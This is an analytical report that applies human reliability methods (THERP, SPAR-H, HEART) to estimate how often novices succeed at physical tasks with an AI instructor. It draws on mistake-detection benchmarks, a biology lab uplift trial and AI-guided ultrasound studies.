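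An AI can also fail as a checker because of how people use it. Swain and Guttmann observed an assembly plant where inspectors were supposed to look up the correct torque for each bolt and watch the meter as the assembler tightened it. Instead, an inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be, and the assembler looked at the inspector rather than the meter while tightening the bolt. An analyst who assumed that inspectors caught the usual 90 percent of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten. A text-only AI that asks whether the diode is the right way round and accepts the answer is in much the same position as that inspector.

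A camera helps only if the error is visible. Swain and Guttmann's values assume that the checker can observe the equipment's state directly, without interpretation. A checker can read a resistor's label this way, but can't see that a shiny solder joint doesn't conduct or that a wire is loose inside a crimped terminal. For these steps, the instructor could ask the follower to test the connection with a borrowed meter, which moves the check towards the hands-on type, with its 0.01 chance of a miss. The follower would have to take the measurement correctly, but reading a digital display is much easier than judging solder by eye.

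Relying on a checker could also make the follower careless. Swain and Guttmann call this concern a misconception, because the worker's error rate would have to rise enough to cancel the checker's benefit, and they knew of no such case in the work they studied. The follower would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel the benefit of a checker who misses one error in ten, but only twice as many if the checker misses half. Doubling seems possible for a beginner who stops reading labels because the AI is watching.

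### How well AI models detect mistakes on video

The closest measurements of a watching instructor come from cooking. Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026), in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, trained a version of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, to compare first-person videos with written recipes. The model saw one frame per second and had no access to later parts of the video. It judged each action once the action was over. The better of their two designs gave these results on 58 test videos:

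| Kind of mistake | Example | Mistakes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Modification: doing the step differently | Stirring with a knife instead of a spoon | 28 of 33 (85%) |
| Addition: doing something the recipe doesn't include | Adding raisins | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| Slip: failing to achieve the purpose of the step | Pouring water into the wrong bowl | 11 of 19 (58%) |

Overall, the model found 52 of 68 mistakes (76 percent), which is between THERP's values for a reader and for routine checking. It did worst on slips, the only kind that by definition needs correcting. With only 19 slips, the true detection rate for them could be from about a third to four fifths. The scoring was also strict, since a detection counted only if the model gave the right label and roughly the right time. A real assistant might help by detecting that something was wrong, even if it couldn't identify the mistake.

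If an AI caught 76 percent of the hurried novice's errors and the novice fixed every error it caught, the kit would succeed 71 percent of the time. If the AI caught only 58 percent, the rate for slips, the kit would succeed 54 percent of the time.

False alarms would reduce this benefit. The published figures imply that the model reported eight mistakes in the 33 videos that contained none, or about one for every 50 correct actions. At that rate, a 120-step job would produce about 2.3 false alarms. The hurried novice makes 1.44 real errors per kit, and the model would catch 1.1 of them, so about two alarms in three would be false. If one false alarm in ten led the follower to ruin good work, the success rate would fall from 71 to 57 percent. A follower who learned to ignore the alarms would also lose the benefit of the true ones.

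Late detection also limits recovery. A model that judges an action only after it ends would detect an overheated component too late. The model identified about 98 percent of skipped steps, but only after the video ended, because until then the person might still have gone back to do them. An instructor that requires a fixed order could report a skipped step sooner.

These results also depended on training. Feldman and colleagues trained and tuned their system on 148 videos of mistakes in the same five recipes. On a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed mistakes and false alarms, the trained model got 84.1, while the same model without this training got 8.9. A similar set of videos probably doesn't exist for mistakes in building a particular voltmeter.

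Larger models may need less preparation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a much larger Qwen model, which received a list of steps and a complete recording but no special training. On videos from the same collection, it correctly classified 84 percent of actions as right or wrong. It scored 41 out of 100 for locating and identifying mistakes, slightly above the 39 of the best specially trained system in the comparison. On a second collection, with longer videos and 24 recipes, it scored 18. Ozsoy and colleagues calculated this score differently from Feldman and colleagues, so their 41 can't be compared with Feldman's 84.1. The model also processed each video only after the recording had ended, too late for its advice to help.

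*EgoErrorVQA* (2026), a benchmark with eight categories of procedural error, likewise found that current models lag behind people at detecting and classifying mistakes.

Models stronger than Qwen may do better, and electronics may be easier or harder than cooking. A diode's stripe is small, but the follower can hold the part up to the camera. The larger gap in the evidence is that it covers only detection. To recover from an error, the follower also has to understand the alert, believe it and fix the error. Feldman and colleagues used recorded videos, so nobody could respond to an alert, and they leave live use to future work.

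### When the instructor is wrong

So far, the calculation has assumed that every instruction is correct. Suppose instead that each step has a probability q of containing a wrong instruction that nobody catches and that spoils the result. If these mistakes are independent of the follower's own uncorrected errors, which have probability p per step, then

P(success) = (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − q)ⁿ

The second factor is a ceiling that no amount of care by the follower can raise:

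| Follower | q = 0 | q = 0.0003 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.003 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes an error | 100% | 96% | 89% | 70% | 30% |
| Hurried novice, nine errors in ten fixed | 87% | 84% | 77% | 60% | 26% |
| Calm novice, no errors fixed | 70% | 67% | 62% | 49% | 21% |

If an AI instructor is right 99 times in 100, even a person who follows every instruction perfectly would finish the kit less than a third of the time.

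For comparison, Swain and Guttmann estimate a 0.003 chance that a human writer of a procedure makes an error in any given item, and another 0.003 chance that the writer leaves out an item that should be there. These are their standard values for errors of commission and omission, not measurements of technical writers. They cover only the items that the writer intended to include. Swain and Guttmann saw no way to quantify the chance that a procedure fails to anticipate a situation.

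#### One mistake, many followers

Followers make slips independently of one another. One person swaps two resistors, another forgets a screw, and most people do neither. But a wrong instruction in a printed manual reaches everyone who buys the kit. If q is 0.003, a 120-step manual has about a 30 percent chance of containing at least one wrong instruction, in which case nobody who follows it exactly will succeed.

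A calm novice with q at 0.003 has a 49 percent chance of completing one kit. Three independent attempts would give an 86 percent chance of at least one success. If the AI gives the same wrong instructions each time, the chance is only 68 percent, because trying again cannot help someone who is following a faulty procedure.

An AI's answers vary from one conversation to the next, so its mistakes are probably less uniform than a manual's. But a model that is wrong about how the kit works may well repeat the same error in different words. It may also check the follower's work against its own wrong instruction and approve it. When the same AI instructs and checks, this kind of error could make its failures in the two roles almost completely dependent, however clearly it can see the work.

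Shared mistakes are at least easier to find. Swain and Guttmann recommend trying out every procedure before release, since one trial can reveal an error that would otherwise mislead everyone. A kit maker could test a fixed set of AI instructions this way, but nobody can pretest instructions that an AI generates during the job.

#### Why a beginner may not notice

The staff who tested the emergency feedwater system knew enough to correct a procedure whose steps were in the wrong order. The follower doesn't know enough about voltmeters to correct a similar mistake and will probably do what the AI says.

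Wrong instructions can mislead even experts. In a simulated reactor accident, a highly skilled operator spent several minutes running between sections of a control panel looking for a critical switch because the procedure gave the wrong four-digit number. The operator said afterwards that people tend to trust the written word.

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos met a similar problem while designing their study, when they asked volunteers to use a version of ChatGPT that accepted video, audio and text. Its instructions frequently included pressing a red button on laboratory equipment that had no red button. The volunteers also found the video and audio distracting and mostly relied on text. For the main study, the researchers switched to ChatGPT o1 with its "deep research" mode, which seemed to solve the problem. They do not report how many instructions were wrong, so q cannot be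 estimated from this case. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

The missing button is a fairly benign error because the follower cannot carry out the instruction and has a reason to ask again, though it can still do harm if the follower presses another button instead. An instruction to push a plug into the neighbouring socket is more dangerous if the plug fits. The number of complaints from followers would therefore be a poor guide to q, since it would mostly count the mistakes that followers notice.

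### AI assistants in existing methods

None of the three methods has a PSF for an AI assistant. HEART's type H comes closest because it includes an automatic supervisor that interprets the situation accurately. Its nominal HEP is 0.00002, which is 150 times lower than the figure for following a procedure with some checking. But the type H figure applies only when the supervisor is accurate, so it cannot help an analyst who is unsure whether the AI is right.

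In SPAR-H, an analyst could spread the AI's benefits across several PSFs. Rating ergonomics as good because the AI explains the display would halve the action HEP, and rating work processes as good because the AI supervises would halve it again. If the analyst then allowed for recovery because the AI checks the work, they would be counting the same supervision twice. It would be clearer to leave those PSFs at nominal and estimate recovery and instructor errors separately.

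Some researchers use language models in HRA to imitate operators rather than instruct them. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents play control-room crews in re-enactments of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulated Three Mile Island crew took 134.8 minutes to reach a decision that took about 138 minutes in reality. A moderator program secretly corrected agents whose behaviour became historically implausible, so the close match is weaker evidence than it seems.

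Xiao and colleagues argue that older methods have no proper model of how junior staff defer to authority and keep quiet about their doubts. THERP's levels of dependence address this only in part, because they assign a fixed number to the whole relationship. A beginner has good reason to defer to an AI that seems to know a lot about voltmeters, and if they can't find the red button it describes, they may assume the mistake is their own.

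### The missing values

The studies described here do not measure q for a physical job, or how often a beginner fixes an error after an AI points it out. They also do not show how often an AI approves work that follows its own wrong instruction, or how much its reassurance lowers error rates under pressure. The only figures from AI systems are the detection rates from cooking videos, which cover only part of recovery.

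Some of these values would be fairly easy to obtain. An expert could read the transcripts of 25 jobs of 120 steps each, and nobody would have to build anything. If none of the 3,000 instructions was wrong, q would probably be below 0.001, provided the jobs were different enough that a single misunderstanding could not affect them all. For recovery, researchers could plant 100 faults in half-built kits, give the kits to beginners with an AI instructor, and count how many remained at the end. That would measure detection and repair together, to within about ten percentage points.

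## Measured results of novices guided by AI

Depending on how they use the error tables, analysts can predict anything from near-certain failure to near-certain success for the voltmeter kit. A few research groups have instead had inexperienced people do real physical work with an AI's help and counted how many succeeded. None of the trials below involved building a device, and the AI directed the work much more closely in some than in others.

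### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

The largest trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do in biology, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The LLM group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available for roughly the last two weeks.

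The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They received a goal for each of five tasks but no instructions, and had to choose their own methods and materials. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Assessors checked each sample against fixed criteria without knowing which group it came from.

The main measure was success at all three "core" tasks, which together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate.

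| Outcome | LLMs and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for cell culture came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the LLM group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet group (p = 0.025). This result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because the researchers used one-sided tests and did not correct for testing several tasks.

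The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to LLMs multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore likely, but the LLMs may have made no difference. A tripling of the success rate is unlikely, at least with LLMs from mid-2025.

The LLM group also got further on tasks it didn't finish. A larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

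Many experts had expected a larger effect. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 40 percent of the LLM group and 19 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Specialists and skilled forecasters who were surveyed predicted 27 and 12 percent. These expectations weren't unreasonable given how well the models did on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which covers work done entirely on a computer, access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

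Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so the trial measured how much the models added to videos and web pages. For predicting how often a beginner with an AI will finish a job, the AI group's 5.2 percent success rate is more relevant than the difference between the groups. That rate is based on only four successes, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 13 percent.

### From a completion rate to an error rate

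Suppose a job consists of k required tasks that are equally hard and independent of one another, and a share s of people complete all of them. The success rate for each task is then

s^(1/k)

Active Site's main measure required completing three tasks, so the formula gives a per-task success rate of 0.052^(1/3) = 0.37 for the LLM group and 0.066^(1/3) = 0.40 for the internet group. But in the LLM group, 69 percent actually succeeded at cell culture and fewer than 20 percent at each of the other two tasks.

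The tasks weren't independent either. Multiplying each group's three success rates predicts that about 2.4 people across the whole trial would complete all three tasks, but nine did. Part of the gap arises because people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so multiplying all three rates counts cell culture twice. Correcting this raises the prediction to about four.

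The rest probably reflects differences between people. Successes clustered in the same people, as in the earlier example of a group that is half careful and half error-prone. Of the 23 participants who succeeded at virus production, nine (39 percent) also succeeded at cloning, compared with 17 of the other 130 (13 percent). Ability may explain some of this, because the odds of succeeding at cell culture roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in score on a test of non-verbal reasoning. Attendance probably matters too, since 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions.

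The HEP for a single step depends on how many steps the work contained, which the researchers did not count. If it had 120 steps, a completion rate of 5.2 percent would imply an HEP of 0.024. If it had 1,000, the HEP would be 0.003, the same as THERP's figure for choosing the wrong control. The result could therefore support either a pessimistic or an optimistic view of beginners.

Participants could try again after failing, so the success rate for a task can be much higher than the success rate for a single attempt. Someone with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 49 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Participants who succeeded at cell culture needed a median of three attempts with LLMs and four without. The time limit lowered the success rate, because a person who would have succeeded in the ninth week counted as a failure. The error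 probability per step therefore can't be calculated from the task's success rate and number of steps alone.

The participants also decided when to consult the AI. The LLM group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some people hardly used the models and 40 percent never uploaded an image. They were more like technicians who can phone an expert than technicians who have every step read out to them. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, but they may have asked for more help when they were struggling, so this doesn't show that the advice was useless.

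### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

The low success rates could be due to poor manual skill, poor instructions or both. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) investigated the cause using the LLM group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the cloning task, in which the hands-on work could succeed only if people first chose suitable materials and a suitable method. An AI should be able to help with those choices, since they require no manual skill.

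| Stage of the cloning task | People in the LLM group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The notebooks show that only 29 people could have succeeded at the hands-on work, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41 percent. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, which would have made the rate 21 percent if all 56 had used them. But many had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

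This estimate may be too high for the whole group, because people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, 31 of the 60 people who requested materials would have failed on their last attempt even if they had done the laboratory work perfectly.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. The 31 failures don't provide a value for q, the chance that an instruction is wrong, because they concern a few decisions rather than a series of steps. Some participants may also have misunderstood good advice or given the model too little information.

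These mistakes were partly due to the age of the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential ones, and that the older models performed much worse with poorly written prompts. If all 60 people had used the right materials and method, and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 people, or 32 percent of the whole group, would have succeeded at cloning, twice the actual rate. If completion of all three core tasks had risen in proportion, it would have gone from 5 to about 11 percent. Better advice on the other tasks could have raised it further.

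This is a calculation from old data. No hands-on trial of novices with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

A smaller trial at Los Alamos used ChatGPT o1, an even older model. Romero-Severson and colleagues randomly divided ten laboratory employees with no relevant experience into two groups and gave them a three-day biology procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five people with the AI and the internet finished, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. If the AI made no difference, its group would still have a lead at least this large by chance about one time in four. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, which makes four with the AI and two without, although the paper gives the total without the AI as three.

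The success rates may also overstate what novices could achieve with only the AI and the internet, because an expert helped people who got stuck. Five of the six people who failed on the first attempt did so on the second day, and everyone who reached the third day finished, so one hard stage apparently caused most of the failures.

### Ultrasound with live guidance

AI guides people much more closely in medical ultrasound. To get a useful picture of the heart, the operator must hold a probe in the right place at the right angle, which normally takes a lot of training. The guidance software recognises images and is quite different from the chatbots in the biology trials.

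A well-known example is Caption Guidance, which the American regulator authorised in 2020. The software gives instructions for moving the ultrasound probe, shows the image quality in real time, and records a clip when the quality is good enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes its main trial, in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course and scanned 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8 percent of the scans adequate for assessing the heart's main pumping chamber and checking for fluid around the heart, and 92.5 percent adequate for assessing the size of the right pumping chamber.

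*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (2025) reports a trial of another product, HeartFocus, in which a novice using the software and an expert each scanned the same 240 patients. Five cardiologists assessed the scans without knowing who had made them and found no significant difference on the main measures.

Neither result shows how well the novices would have done without the software. *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment* (2023) compares novices with and without AI guidance on scans used to find injuries after an accident. Thirty operators made 300 scans, and 84 percent of those made with guidance were acceptable, compared with 68 percent of those made without it. The guidance halved the failure rate, from 32 to 16 percent. It also made the scans slower, mostly in the first few rounds.

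*Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users* (Lenning, Garrison and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 novices and 10 experienced junior doctors, who recorded one view of the heart with and without AI assistance. The assistance improved the experienced doctors' images but not the novices'. Perhaps a person needs some skill to act on the software's feedback, though a study with 14 novices could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

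Results can also be worse outside hospitals. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (2026) reports on 181 people in rural and remote communities. Nurses, health workers and general physicians scanned them after online lessons, a day of practical training and online mentoring. Only 72 percent of images taken from beside the breastbone and 55 percent of those taken from near the tip of the heart were good enough for diagnosis. Even with live guidance, the operators did worse in their first ten scans than in later ones.

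These studies share some limits. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most of them measure whether experts consider an image adequate. An adequate image can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. The operators had also received some training. Even the first-semester medical students in *A machine learning algorithm supports ultrasound-naïve novices* (2020) took a two-and-a-half-hour online course beforehand, and 10 of the 19 also had two hours of hands-on practice.

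### Why immediate feedback helps

The students took two and a half to four minutes to record each clip. They could see at once if an image was poor and move the probe. In the Active Site trial, a participant might learn only days later that something had gone wrong, and would then have to repeat much of the work.

The voltmeter kit shows how much this delay could matter. Suppose, as before, that the follower has a 0.2 chance of failing each of ten hard steps. For simplicity, assume that the hard steps are evenly spaced, that the follower never fails the other 110, and that any work can be redone without damaging the parts. If a check finds something wrong, the follower repeats every step since the previous check.

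| When the follower learns of a failure | Average number of steps to finish the kit |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 123 |
| At a check after every 12 steps | 150 |
| At a check after every 60 steps | 366 |
| Only at the end | 1,118 |

The follower is equally unskilled in every row. With immediate feedback, failures add only two or three steps to the job. When feedback comes only at the end, the follower has to do more than nine times as much work, and most of these eventual successes would become failures under a time limit. Practice would reduce all of these figures, but delayed feedback makes it harder to learn which action caused the problem.

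Feedback helps only if it is accurate, and the software in the HeartFocus trial seldom approved a bad image. Of the clips it recorded automatically, 99.7 percent were good enough for diagnosis, compared with 40.5 percent of those that novices recorded manually. The gap probably overstates the benefit of automatic recording, because novices may have recorded manually mainly when they could not get an image that the software would accept.

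This differs from THERP's chance that a checker misses an error, which depends on how many bad images the software checked. If nearly all the novices' images were good, even a careless checker would have approved few bad ones.

Calibrating the kit is the step most like ultrasound, because the display changes immediately with each turn of the screw. Closer guidance would therefore probably help more with calibration than with soldering, unless the follower also tested each joint electrically before moving on.

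### Comparing the results with the predictions

SPAR-H's prediction for the Active Site tasks depends on how the analyst treats the AI. The participants had little experience and received no written procedure, and with those two ratings SPAR-H gives a failure probability of 0.86 for diagnosis and action together. If the analyst counts the AI's advice as an adequate procedure, the probability falls to 0.10.

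The LLM group's failure rates were 0.18 for measuring liquids, 0.31 for cell culture, 0.84 for cloning, 0.82 for virus production and 0.90 for RNA quantification. The prediction of 0.86 is close for the last three tasks and far too high for the first two, while 0.10 is too low for all five. A SPAR-H analyst could rate the tasks differently for complexity, but would have needed to know in advance which ones beginners would find hard. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn its skills from a mentor, but it was much easier than the other core tasks.

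The results show that SPAR-H's action-only figure of 0.003 for an inexperienced person with good instructions cannot be the failure rate for a whole unfamiliar task of this kind. Even with unlimited attempts within the eight weeks, the lowest failure rate in the LLM group was about 60 times higher. The SPAR-H figure assumes good instructions, and the models may often have given bad ones. For cloning, the notebooks partly support this explanation, but even the people with the right materials and method failed 59 percent of the time.

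HEART is harder to test. Its estimate of 0.067 for the kit's calibration stage is within the range of failure rates in the ultrasound studies, but almost any estimate would be, because those rates run from about 1 percent for the nurses' main assessments to 45 percent for the harder view in the rural study.

The trials do not test most of THERP's figures. Nobody counted how often participants picked up the wrong labelled item or forgot a spoken instruction, so THERP's probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 for those errors could be right even though most people failed the harder tasks. Active Site's results show that participants who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another, but THERP's assumption of zero dependence applies to the steps of a written procedure, which the participants did not have.

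The prediction that a calm novice would complete the kit 70 percent of the time is also untested. A fair test would need a fixed list of steps, one attempt, and an AI that directed the person from beginning to end. The ultrasound software comes closest to directing people this way, but it does so for minutes rather than hours.
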